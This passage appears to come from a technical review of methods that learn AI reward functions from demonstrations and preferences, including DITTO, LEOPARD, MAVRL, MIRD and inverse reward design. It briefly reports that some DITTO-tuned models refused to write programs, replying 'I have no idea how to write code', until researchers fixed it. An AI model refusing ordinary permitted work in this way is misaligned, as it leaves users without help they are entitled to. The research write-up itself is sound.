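The researchers also measured how many comparisons it takes to replace a demonstration. One of them wrote four example emails and labelled 500 pairs of emails from the original model. Training on those 500 pairs did not bring the model close to the one trained with DITTO on the four examples. Both emails in a pair usually sounded nothing like the researcher, so choosing between them gave little information about the desired style. Using 500 pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the examples wasn't enough to match DITTO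 either. The result comes from one person, who helped design the method, but it fits the robot simulations, where one demonstration replaced many questions.

Models trained with DITTO can also lose some of their other abilities. Some refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by switching off the personal adjustments for other tasks.

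### Later methods and current practice

Researchers continue to develop ways to learn rewards from written answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) learns a reward model and a language model together from demonstrations alone, and reports better results than fine-tuning. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal make the learned reward simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight measurements, including its length, topic and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. A simple classifier learns to use these measurements to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers, and its score is the reward.

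Despite the title, GPT-5.1, another language model, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations in the main experiment, half for adults and half for children. After fine-tuning on them, a small model beat its original version in 79.0 per cent of decided comparisons, as judged by a different language model. Adding PARED raised this to 85.8 per cent. When Wiliński and colleagues instead trained the fine-tuned model to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings directly, the figure fell to 73.8 per cent. Maximising the ratings seems to have missed the balance between the two qualities that the demonstrations showed.

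In most current practice, however, the reward still comes from comparisons or from a program that checks the answer. Checking works for mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, and Zeng and colleagues describe it as fundamental to training reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 that learned only from these checks mixed languages in its answers. Its developers then added fine-tuning and preference-based training to improve its writing.

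### Whose answer wins

Writers and raters are usually different people. Even when the same contractors do both jobs, RLHF doesn't link each person's ratings to their written answers. A conflict between ratings and written answers may therefore come from errors or from different aims, as in the Atari experiment.

In the sky example, the writers may have given short answers because a full page takes an hour to write. If so, the raters' preference is better evidence. Or the writers may have been physicists who thought one sentence was enough, while the raters took length as a sign of quality. Raters can also make mistakes when they see only part of what happened. The written answers and ratings could be identical in all these cases, so neither RLHF nor AIHF could tell the cases apart.

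The penalty weight and w₁ still determine how the conflict is resolved. Li and colleagues describe w₁ as reflecting how much data there is of each kind. This makes sense if both datasets are noisy samples of one objective, but if writers and raters want different things, setting w₁ this way favours whichever group supplied more data. Tuning either number on a benchmark favours the group whose preferences are closer to what the benchmark rewards. Each number also applies to every prompt, even though the writers may know more about drug doses and the raters may be better judges of whether an explanation is clear.

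When raters disagree, it can be impossible for any reward function to match the majority's preferences. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Some researchers therefore train a model to predict which answer would win a vote, and look for a language model whose answers no rival can beat more than half the time.

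PARED also avoids averaging, by learning one reward from the answers for adults and another from the answers for children, and training a single language model to follow whichever applies. This requires knowing which group each demonstration is for and who is asking. Standard preference data records which answer the rater preferred, but not whether the rater wanted the same thing as the writer.

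## Learning from all the feedback at once: LEOPARD and MAVRL

AIHF fitted one reward for language models to written answers and comparisons together, but most methods that use both demonstrations and preferences still learn from the demonstrations first and then adjust the result to fit the preferences. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, by Brown, Ek and Mullins, introduces LEOPARD ("Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations"), which replaces these stages with a single training process.

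### What staged training can lose

A reward model trained in stages may lose what it learned only from the demonstrations. Suppose the commuter's recorded drives all end at her office, and she then compares automated rides that also end there, judging them on braking and speed. While the model trains on her comparisons, its loss no longer includes the drives, so nothing prevents its score for reaching the office from changing too. Brown, Ek and Mullins think such forgetting is especially likely under strong regularisation, which penalises complicated reward models. The agent may also explore too little during the demonstration stage to make use of the demonstrations.

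The robot arm's software avoided this problem because it used Bayes' rule, which builds every later update on the probabilities estimated from the demonstrations. A neural network keeps only its current weights, so the demonstrations have to stay in the loss during later training.

The standard demonstration rule is hard to use for this because it sums over every possible trajectory. Sampling doesn't easily solve the problem, since realistic alternatives to a demonstration are hard to generate. If the observations are images, for example, most arrangements of pixels don't show any possible scene. DeepIRL, a method of inverse reinforcement learning for neural networks, uses a loss with no lower limit, so the designer has to decide in advance how long to train the reward model.

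### How LEOPARD ranks trajectories

LEOPARD compares only trajectories it already has. It turns feedback into *partial orderings*, rankings that can leave some items unranked relative to each other. A preference ranks one clip above another. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent does, and failed demonstrations, which show what to avoid, rank below all of it. The person can also rank the demonstrations against each other.

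For each trajectory ξ in an ordering, LEOPARD assumes that the person made a Boltzmann-rational choice of ξ over everything ranked below it:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) ÷ [exp(βR(ξ)) + the sum of exp(βR(ξ′)) over every ξ′ ranked below ξ]

For a single preference, this is the Bradley–Terry rule. The loss adds up −log P(ξ) over every trajectory in every ordering, plus a penalty for rewards that jump from one step to the next. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model gives these scores:

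| Trajectory | Reward | Ranked above | P | −log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstration | 3 | All three others | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Agent trajectory A | 1 | Failed demonstration | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Agent trajectory B | 0 | Failed demonstration | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Failed demonstration | −1 | Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The total is 0.63, which is below log 2 (about 0.69). Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that any loss below log 2 means the reward agrees with every ranking. If the model scores a trajectory no higher than one ranked below it, P is at most one half, so that term alone is at least log 2. No other term can be negative, so the total is also at least log 2. The proof leaves out the penalty for jumps, but that penalty is never negative either, so the result still holds.

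A simpler rule lacks this guarantee. It assumes that the person picks any one of the good demonstrations from a pool that also contains the agent's behaviour. A model can satisfy this rule by scoring one demonstration very highly, even if it scores another below the agent's behaviour. Training also raises a demonstration's reward more if the network already scores it highly, which reinforces the network's initial ranking of the demonstrations.

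LEOPARD's guarantee is hard to use in practice because the loss is a sum. With 1,000 preferences, a total below log 2 requires the model to give the person's answers an average probability of about 99.93 per cent. People also make mistakes, and a reward that agrees with every ranking agrees with the mistaken ones too. LEOPARD stops training the reward model when the loss has changed by less than 10 per cent three times in a row, whether or not the loss is below log 2.

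The rankings also assume that the agent never outperforms the demonstrator. The automatic labels in the Atari experiment made a similar assumption, but only about the agent's early play. LEOPARD extends it to all later behaviour, so it would rank the agent's play below a mediocre demonstrator's even when the agent played better.

### When a demonstration and a preference contradict each other

Suppose one ordering puts a demonstration above a clip, and a preference puts the clip above the demonstration. If both have the same β, and x is β times the demonstration's reward minus the clip's, the two terms add up to

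log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + log(1 + eˣ) = log(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is smallest when x is zero, where it equals 2 log 2 (about 1.39). The best fit therefore gives the demonstration and the clip the same reward, and more training can't remove the remaining loss. LEOPARD keeps each preference in its own ordering, so the contradiction doesn't create a circular ranking.

If β is instead 1 for the demonstration and 3 for the preference, the best fit favours the preference and scores the clip 0.45 higher, with a loss of 1.17. The loss is still above log 2 because one of the two rankings has to be wrong.

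A designer could treat loss that remains after training as a sign of conflict, but it doesn't show the cause. Someone who carelessly answers the same question both ways produces the same loss of 1.39.

The network can also fit conflicting feedback with almost no loss. In LEOPARD's experiments, the preferences compare the agent's clips with each other, never with a demonstration, so preferences and demonstrations can conflict only through what the network learns from them. Suppose the commuter drives with a one-second gap but prefers automated rides with a two-second gap. If the gap is the network's only input, the rankings clash. But if the input also shows that her own driving wobbles slightly, the network could satisfy every ranking by rewarding both wide gaps and wobbling. Brown, Ek and Mullins observe that it is usually easy for reward models to separate demonstrations from the agent's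 behaviour. That keeps the loss low, but the commuter's car could then wobble as well as keep the gap she prefers.

### What LEOPARD's experiments found

The team tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments. In Half Cheetah and Ant, robots learn to run. In Cliff Walking, the agent must cross a grid without falling off an edge, and in Lunar Lander it must land a spacecraft. Each result is the average of 16 runs with different random seeds. The table gives final scores under the true reward, using the best setting for each rival method.

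| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations and preferences | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| DeepIRL, then preference training | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP, good demonstrations and preferences | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| DeepIRL, good demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
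| LEOPARD, preferences only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

LEOPARD beat the other two methods in every environment when all three had good demonstrations and preferences. DeepIRL did worse in every environment when preference training followed it. Forgetting could explain this, but the staged version also had only half as many demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

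No single type or mixture of feedback did best in every environment. Good demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, while adding preferences did best on Half Cheetah. For Cliff Walking, Brown, Ek and Mullins write that the full mixture did best, but in their final scores, good and failed demonstrations without preferences did better. The total amount of feedback was fixed, so combining good demonstrations with preferences meant using half as much of each. On Half Cheetah, the combination's lead of 5,650 to 5,020 is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference. The results suggest that a designer can replace half the demonstrations with preferences with little loss in performance, but not that the mixture is reliably better.

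Two choices affect how LEOPARD compares with the other methods. The team set the amount of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with a single type, and that amount may not suit the other methods. The team also removed Cliff Walking runs with extremely low scores, which excluded two of LEOPARD's 16 runs with both signals and between one and seven of the staged method's 16, depending on its setting.

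AILP, the weakest method on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, has much better results in its own paper, *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023). It trains a *discriminator*, a network that distinguishes demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator. Once the agent imitates perfectly, the discriminator scores everything the same, so it can't rank two trajectories. AILP therefore adds the log-probability that the agent would have taken each action to the discriminator's score. With a perfect discriminator, the sum is the log-probability that the demonstrator would have taken that action, which doesn't depend on the agent. AILP then penalises this reward whenever it scores a preferred trajectory below the rejected one.

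The weight on that penalty determines how much each signal matters. In tests on six simulated robot tasks, AILP behaved almost as if it had been given no preferences at a weight of 0.1, and almost as if it had been given no demonstrations at 100. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the two losses may conflict during training.

Preferences could still make up for poor demonstrations. On a window-opening task, nine demonstrations from software that couldn't reliably do the task led to a success rate of 28 per cent. Adding one comparison for every 5,000 steps of practice raised it to 92 per cent. Brown, Ek and Mullins tested only AILP's loss functions, without its initial exploration or its way of choosing questions, which may partly explain its low scores in their experiment.

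### What to compare a demonstration with

LEOPARD compares a demonstration with the agent's behaviour, whereas Mehta and Losey compare it with copies of itself that have been slightly bent at random. They train the reward model to score the original above the copies. They treat a *correction*, where someone pushes the robot's arm onto a better path, in the same way, and also train the model to score the corrected segment above the robot's original one. They model preferences with the Bradley–Terry rule and give all three kinds of feedback equal weight.

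This suits a robot arm, because the arm can usually still follow a slightly bent path. Brown, Ek and Mullins object that it shows only that a demonstration is better than its neighbours, not better than most other behaviour. Systematic errors are also a problem. If a stiff control makes someone hold the arm too high, many of the bent copies will be lower and closer to what she wanted, but the software will still rank them below her demonstration. LEOPARD's ranking is safer at the start of training, since even a clumsy demonstration is probably better than an untrained agent's movements.

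Mehta and Losey also tested their method with real people. Fifteen participants physically taught a robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table. Each person used four methods and gave six pieces of feedback for each. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, the unified method came closer to the ideal trajectory than the staged Atari method did on all three tasks. On only one task, it was significantly better than directly copying the person's actions. Participants thought the unified method had learned the task better than the other methods.

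The Atari method had only two demonstrations and four comparisons, although its designers had used thousands. The unified method may therefore have an advantage mainly when feedback is very scarce.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues found in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that ranking demonstrations above random behaviour worked better than ranking them above other imperfect attempts. They trained a separate reward model for each of six feedback types and combined the models afterwards. No single type was best in all ten of their simulated environments. The most effective type was generally a description of how good a group of similar situations is, but demonstrations did better for a swimming robot.

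### MAVRL: a distribution over rewards

Baur, Metz and colleagues train one model on four kinds of feedback in *MAVRL*, short for "Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning". LEOPARD finds a single reward function, whereas MAVRL's network gives each action in each state a mean reward and a variance, which represents how uncertain that reward is. Training maximises

(average log-probability of all the feedback) − λ₁ × (distance from the initial belief) + λ₂ × (consistency with predicted future rewards).

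The average is over rewards drawn from the learned distribution. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution, which discourages the model from becoming confident without evidence.

Like Ghosal and colleagues, MAVRL treats a demonstration as a series of separate choices, so it needs the total future reward each action would lead to. Calculating this exactly would mean solving the whole task again for every candidate reward. MAVRL instead uses a second network to estimate it, and the consistency term keeps the two networks in agreement.

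Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry rule. For ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5, the model allows the steps between scores to be uneven. For *stops*, where a person halts the agent, it assumes that the chance of stopping rises as the agent's poor actions accumulate. Maps of the learned rewards in simple grid worlds show that the types have different gaps:

| Feedback | What it determines well | What it leaves uncertain or gets wrong |
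|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the demonstrator's path | Most places away from that path |
| Preferences | Broad differences across the grid | Can overrate places that trajectories often pass through |
| Ratings | Where the goal is | Rewards around the goal |
| Stops | Which areas to avoid | What to do instead |

These gaps suggest that the types of feedback should work well together. In tests on three grid worlds, scored on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal, a model trained on all four types scored 100, 100 and 95. The best single type scored 84, 95 and 78. However, the combined model had the full amount of every type, so it had more feedback in total.

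In another test, the team gave every combination the same total amount of feedback, 64 pieces in the grid worlds and 256 on Lunar Lander.

| Environment | Preferences | Demonstrations | Preferences and demonstrations | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 45 | 68 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70 | 61 | 60 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 | 45 | 56 | 56 | 46 |
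| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 94 | 101 | 112 |

Preferences and demonstrations together did better than either alone only in the cliff grid, and the margin was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Much of the advantage in the earlier test may therefore have come from having more feedback. Baur and colleagues suggest that the training signals from the two may sometimes conflict. On two other control tasks, almost every combination scored close to 100.

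The trap grid results also show that a more accurate learned reward doesn't always lead to better behaviour. The team measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, ignoring differences that don't affect which behaviour is best. Using all four types of feedback gave the smallest distance of any combination, 0.48, but the resulting behaviour scored only 46. Preferences alone gave a distance of 0.63 and a score of 75.

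The environments in which people give feedback may matter as much as the kind of feedback they give. Larian and colleagues developed a method that selects environments that reveal different parts of the reward, then selects feedback within them. With the same budget, the learned rewards worked better in new environments than rewards learned from feedback spread uniformly.

### Weights that depend on trust

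Baur and colleagues say that MAVRL needs no manual balancing between feedback types, but the assumed reliability of each type still sets its influence, much as β does in LEOPARD. They tested MAVRL with one type of feedback made far noisier than assumed.

With noisy preferences, the model using all four types of feedback still scored between 90 and 92 in the three grid worlds. With noisy demonstrations, it scored only 38, 50 and 73, despite also learning from the other three types. The demonstrations were almost random (β = 0.1), but the model treated them as highly reliable (β = 10).

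MAVRL's tuning also relied on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally know. In the equal-budget test, the team searched for the training settings and division of feedback that gave the highest true return. A designer working with a real person would need another way to choose them.

### Feedback from one true reward

Nearly all of LEOPARD's simulated feedback came from one reward function. Agents trained to maximise it produced the good demonstrations, and agents trained to minimise it produced the failed ones. A program compared clips using the same reward, making random mistakes. In Cliff Walking, the program also favoured clips that ended nearer the goal, to imitate human intuition.

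The experiments therefore show how efficiently LEOPARD learns when all of a person's feedback reflects the same objective, but not what it would do for the commuter, who keeps one gap when driving and wants a different one as a passenger.

Baur and colleagues also generated every demonstration, preference, rating and stop in MAVRL's tests from one true reward, and they leave real human feedback for future work. Their noisy demonstrations came from a less reliable demonstrator, not from one with a different objective. AILP's tests also used simulated feedback based on a single reward. Mehta and Losey used real people but assigned them the tasks, so their study doesn't test what happens when a person's own signals disagree.

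Baur and colleagues suggest that MAVRL's uncertainty could help a designer check whether different types of feedback are consistent. Combined uncertainty can be misleading, though. Suppose the commuter's drives suggest that she wants a gap of 1 second, give or take 0.1, while her preferences suggest 2 seconds, give or take 0.1. If both estimates are bell curves, multiplying them gives 1.5 seconds, give or take 0.07. The combined estimate is more certain than either original estimate, even though it falls well outside both ranges. The designer would have to estimate the gap from each signal separately to notice the conflict.

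## When the two signals imply contradictory rewards

The commuter drives to work fast. As a passenger, she tries a fast ride and a slow one and prefers the slow one. Suppose the car's software considers three candidate rewards, one each for fast, medium and slow driving, starts with equal probabilities for all three, and uses a β of 1 for both signals.

| Candidate | Reward for fast, medium, slow | Probability that she demonstrates fast | Probability that she prefers slow to fast | Product |
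|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| B | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212 | 0.500 | 0.106 |

Rescaled to add up to one, the products give C a probability of 40 per cent, and A and B 30 per cent each. After ten fast drives and ten preferences for slow driving, the probability of C, that she likes medium driving best, reaches 90 per cent, although she has never driven that way or chosen it.

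C is the most probable because it makes neither observation very unlikely. Under C, fast and slow have equal reward, so she is equally likely to choose either. A and B each fit one signal well and the other badly. If the designer removed C from the list, A and B would stay at 50 per cent each, however many such pairs of observations the software received.

The 90 per cent figure for C is relative only to A and B. Under C, the commuter should demonstrate medium driving 58 per cent of the time, and ten fast drives in a row have a probability of about one in 5.5 million. A and B each make one of the two signals even less likely than that. A designer who looked at the probabilities before rescaling them would see that no candidate fits both signals, but rescaling hides this.

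### Reliability decides the answer

A small change in the assumed reliability of either signal gives a different winner.

| β for demonstrations | β for preferences | Winner after one pair | Winner after ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C (medium), 40% | C (medium), 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | B (slow), 45% | B (slow), 86% |
| 1 | 0.5 | A (fast), 51% | A (fast), 99% |

The commuter has done and said the same things throughout, so the designer's two β values determine which style the software infers she wants. With β for preferences at 1, the software ranks B above C once β for demonstrations drops below 0.70. Few designers could say from general knowledge whether a driver's β is 0.6 or 0.8.

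Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring β by giving a person a known objective, such as rewards for squares of different colours in a grid world, and collecting feedback while she pursues it. They then choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. In a study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, measuring β improved what the software learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

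This would help if the commuter drove fast because the pedals were awkward. But if she wants one style as a driver and another as a passenger, both values of β would be high and the contradiction would remain, because the procedure only measures how well she pursues an objective that someone else gives her.

### Retreating to a broader distribution

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a similar conflict. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always chooses cake. A method that learns from her words confidently infers that she prefers toast, and a method that learns from her choices confidently infers that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is confidently wrong. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to cake in weak moments.

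Multiplying likelihoods works well when rewards differ for harmless reasons. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each of several environments, and software combined them on the assumption that each produced good behaviour in its own environment. This took people 51.4 per cent less time than writing a single reward to cover all the environments. But when one of the rewards is wrong, every candidate gets a low probability from at least one source, and rescaling those probabilities can produce confidence in something like C. Better models of human bias would reduce the problem, but a perfect model is very hard to get. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the software to spread its probability over more rewards when its sources conflict.

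How widely to spread it depends on what the distribution is for. They have in mind a robot that acts while it is still learning, since nobody wants a household robot that has to find out how to paint the walls before it can bake a cake. The robot should do something useful now, avoid destroying options that the person may turn out to want, and ask good questions. For two input rewards that are weighted sums of features, this suggests four desiderata:

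- **Mixed weights.** Every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other should remain possible. If errors affect a few weights in each input independently, at least one of the two weights for a feature is usually right.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Rewards that balance two features anywhere between the inputs' balances should remain possible.
- **Shared behaviour.** If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should too. A robot whose inputs both favour washing dishes with soap shouldn't need to ask about soap.
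- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two inputs produce should come up about equally often.

A flight booking shows why intermediate trade-offs need their own condition. Alice's assistant can book a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. She has asked for the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour and favors the $9 flight. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour and favors the $1 flight. Taking one weight from each signal gives −1 for both or −9 for both. Either way, an hour is worth one dollar and the $2 flight is best. The $6 flight is best only if an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3 to her, so the assistant would never consider it without the intermediate trade-offs. Ideally, it would keep all four flights open and ask her.

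The desiderata can also conflict with each other. When both inputs agree on behaviour Alice doesn't want, the condition on shared behaviour makes the software treat that behaviour as definitely what she wants.

### Inverse reward design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method builds on an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She tries it on maps without lava and never thinks about lava, so a robot that optimizes her reward literally may later drive into some.

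Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces on the test maps).

Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so her reward provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains uncertain about it. One way to approximate the calculation is to pretend she gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces and run inverse reinforcement learning on them.

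### MIRD and MIRD-IF

*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) also goes from rewards to behaviour and back. To draw one reward from its distribution, the software does the following:

1. It draws a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. A share b comes from a Boltzmann-rational agent pursuing one input reward, and the rest from an agent pursuing the other.
3. It runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if a single person had produced it, and keeps the resulting reward.

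Repeating these steps with new values of b gives the distribution over rewards. In their experiments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, with about 41 per cent of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many of the sampled rewards therefore produce nearly the same behaviour as one of the two input rewards.

The third step finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average feature totals as the simulated set. Every sampled reward therefore leads to totals between those of the two inputs, and if both inputs lead to the same total for a feature, so does every sample. This means MIRD satisfies the strictest version of the condition on shared behaviour. Because the true reward is a weighted sum of the same totals, following a sampled reward can't be worse than following the worse input. This guarantee is weak if both inputs are bad, and it holds only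 in the environment the software simulated.

For the commuter, the inputs would be A, learned from her drives, and B, learned from her answers. With a β of 1, both simulated agents drive at medium speed 24 per cent of the time. Whatever b is, at least one of the other two speeds, fast or slow, makes up 38 per cent or more of the simulated drives. With enough simulated drives, no reward that MIRD samples will rank medium first. The software remains uncertain between fast and slow, which reflects the evidence better than 90 per cent confidence in medium.

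In the flight example, the simulated bookings are nearly all for the $1 or the $9 flight, which have the largest totals of dollars plus hours (10, against 7 and 8 for the others). A weighted sum of price and duration can reproduce an even mixture of these two only by favouring expensive, long flights. This reward behaves acceptably on the original list, since it books only flights that one of the inputs would book. With a new list, it could choose a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another.

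A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents pursuing all the mixed-weight rewards instead of only the two inputs. The commuter example has four: A, B, one that gives 2 points each to fast and slow, and C, which takes its weight for fast from B and its weight for slow from A. MIRD-IF therefore keeps medium driving as a possibility without concentrating on it. It satisfies the conditions on mixed weights, intermediate trade-offs and balance, but only a weak version of the condition on shared behaviour. The number of mixtures doubles with every feature on which the inputs differ, so ten such features give 1,024.

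### The kitchen experiment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be reversed. The planner scores each action by its expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is how much the action reduces the reward the robot could still obtain, compared with doing nothing, averaged over the reward functions in the distribution.

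In one test, the first input gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 points for toast, and both gave 1 point for pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which is the next step towards either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it did not use the flour, because one of the mixed rewards gives 1 point for pasta and none for cake or toast.

Which result is right depends on how far the designer trusts the inputs. If the designer trusts that pasta isn't the best dish, making dough is useful progress and leaving the flour alone wastes time. If each input may have overrated the dish it ranks highest, making dough could rule out the dish the person wanted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when a robot has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution still includes the true reward.

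Broadening the distribution indiscriminately stopped the robot from doing something both inputs favoured. One of the simpler methods used a bell curve centred on the average of the two inputs. Cake had a reward of 1 in one input and about 0.1 in the other, but under the curve it still had a 22 per cent chance of a negative reward, so the robot didn't bake one. The robot did bake a cake with MIRD and MIRD-IF.

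In the last test, one input gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the inputs always led the robot to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast just because its reward was larger. Sometimes they led the robot to do nothing instead of making dough, because inverse reinforcement learning had assigned dough a negative reward.

None of these tests started from a person's demonstrations and preferences. MIRD takes two finished rewards as input, so a designer would first have to learn one from the commuter's drives and another from her answers, using a human model for each. MIRD then treats a reward learned from three drives the same as one learned from three hundred, unless the designer changes how it draws b. It also requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest extending it to neural networks,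 but each sample needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation to be practical.

### Acting while uncertain

A broad distribution won't necessarily make a robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out that maximising the average reward over a distribution is the same as maximising the mean reward function, so the distribution's spread doesn't affect the robot's choice. After the commuter's first drive and first answer, medium driving is worth 1 point under all three candidates, while fast and slow average 0.6. The car drives at medium speed, as it would if the software gave C a probability of 1.

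The robot near the lava instead took the path with the best worst-case score over a sample of rewards. This rule kept it away from lava in simple maps, but would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Worst cases also depend on where zero is set for each reward. If only A and B are left, medium has a worst case of 1 and the other styles 0. Adding 10 to every score in A doesn't change which style scores highest under A, but slow then has the best worst case, at 2. A designer therefore has to choose a common reference point, such as average behaviour on the test maps.

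*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a gentler rule that penalises actions on which simulated annotators disagree. For the commuter, this rule would also favour medium, the only style that scores the same under all the candidates. Caution can therefore produce the compromise that the broader distribution was meant to avoid.

Uncertainty is more useful if the robot can still learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a two-player game in which the human knows the reward function, the robot doesn't, and both receive the human's reward. The robot then has a reason to find out what she wants before it commits to an action. If an answer could reveal for certain which of A, B and C is right, the car's average reward would rise from 1 to 1.6, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces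 the reward by less than 0.6. The robot also has to keep its options open, because the answer is useless if it has already used up the flour.

In this game, the human also has a reason to teach, so her demonstrations can differ from what she would otherwise do. In one example, she values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples would earn her 1.02 points, and one of each would earn her 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 points, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, even though her own two items are then worth 0.02 points less. Software that assumes she simply made the items she values most would misread her demonstration.

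Once the robot has no more chances to learn, its best policy in this game is again to maximise the mean reward. The result then depends on what it asked and how it interpreted the answers.

### Detecting a conflict

Software has to detect a conflict before it can ask about it. *GD²PO* (2026), a method for training models on several rewards at once, measures the share of sampled outputs that score above average on one reward and below average on another. When the rewards were for helpfulness and safety, this share stayed substantial throughout training. The method filters out these conflicting outputs. *GPDPO* (2026) argues that such filtering can discard useful information, and that whether an output counts as conflicting depends heavily on the other outputs in its group. Among the outputs that would be filtered out, it finds pairs in which one is better on at least one reward and worse on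 none, and trains on those comparisons.

Both methods start from separate rewards, and a designer can also learn separate rewards from the commuter's drives and answers. A and B would then disagree about fast and slow rides, and the software could flag this before combining them. *LEMUR* (2026) instead keeps a separate reward model for each of two simulated teachers. On a simulated running robot, it retained over 90 per cent of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards, even when one teacher weighted two goals 0.9 to 0.1 and the other did the reverse. Keeping the rewards separate suits people who can each have their own robot behaviour, or a commuter who wants one style as a driver and another as a passenger. It doesn't settle how the car should drive her when both rewards are about the same ride.

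Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for problems within the demonstrations themselves. Someone who pays attention to a feature, such as a cup's distance from a laptop, tends to keep it about the same in every demonstration. If the distance varies widely, she may not care about it, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature and asks her to demonstrate again with it in mind. The software gives each feature its own β, low for features she seemed to neglect in the first round and high for the same features in the second.

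This check would miss the commuter's conflict. She drives fast every day, so her speed varies little, and the software would treat speed as the feature she had taught best.

### Asking, and trusting the answer

Merker and colleagues tested their explanations with twelve people and a real robot arm. New demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by about 2 per cent of the possible range when the robot named the neglected feature, and lowered it by about the same amount when the robot gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour. Part of the difference may come from the separate values of β, which were justified only when the robot had directed people's attention. The robot also always named the right feature, whereas a real detector would sometimes name the wrong one.

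The same team's later method, *Asking Smarter Questions*, collects preferences instead of new demonstrations. It first edits its starting belief about the reward, keeping what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features and discarding what it learned about neglected ones. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0 per cent over the standard approach after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. In a study with twelve people, the edited starting belief and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about each helped, and they helped more together.

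The approach resolves conflicts feature by feature, using demonstrations for some features and preferences for others. If it chooses the wrong signal for a feature, it discards good evidence. When people are told which feature to focus on, their answers also don't show how to balance that feature against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, questions that included this guidance helped at first, but performance later declined. One participant "liked balancing" the features without such guidance.

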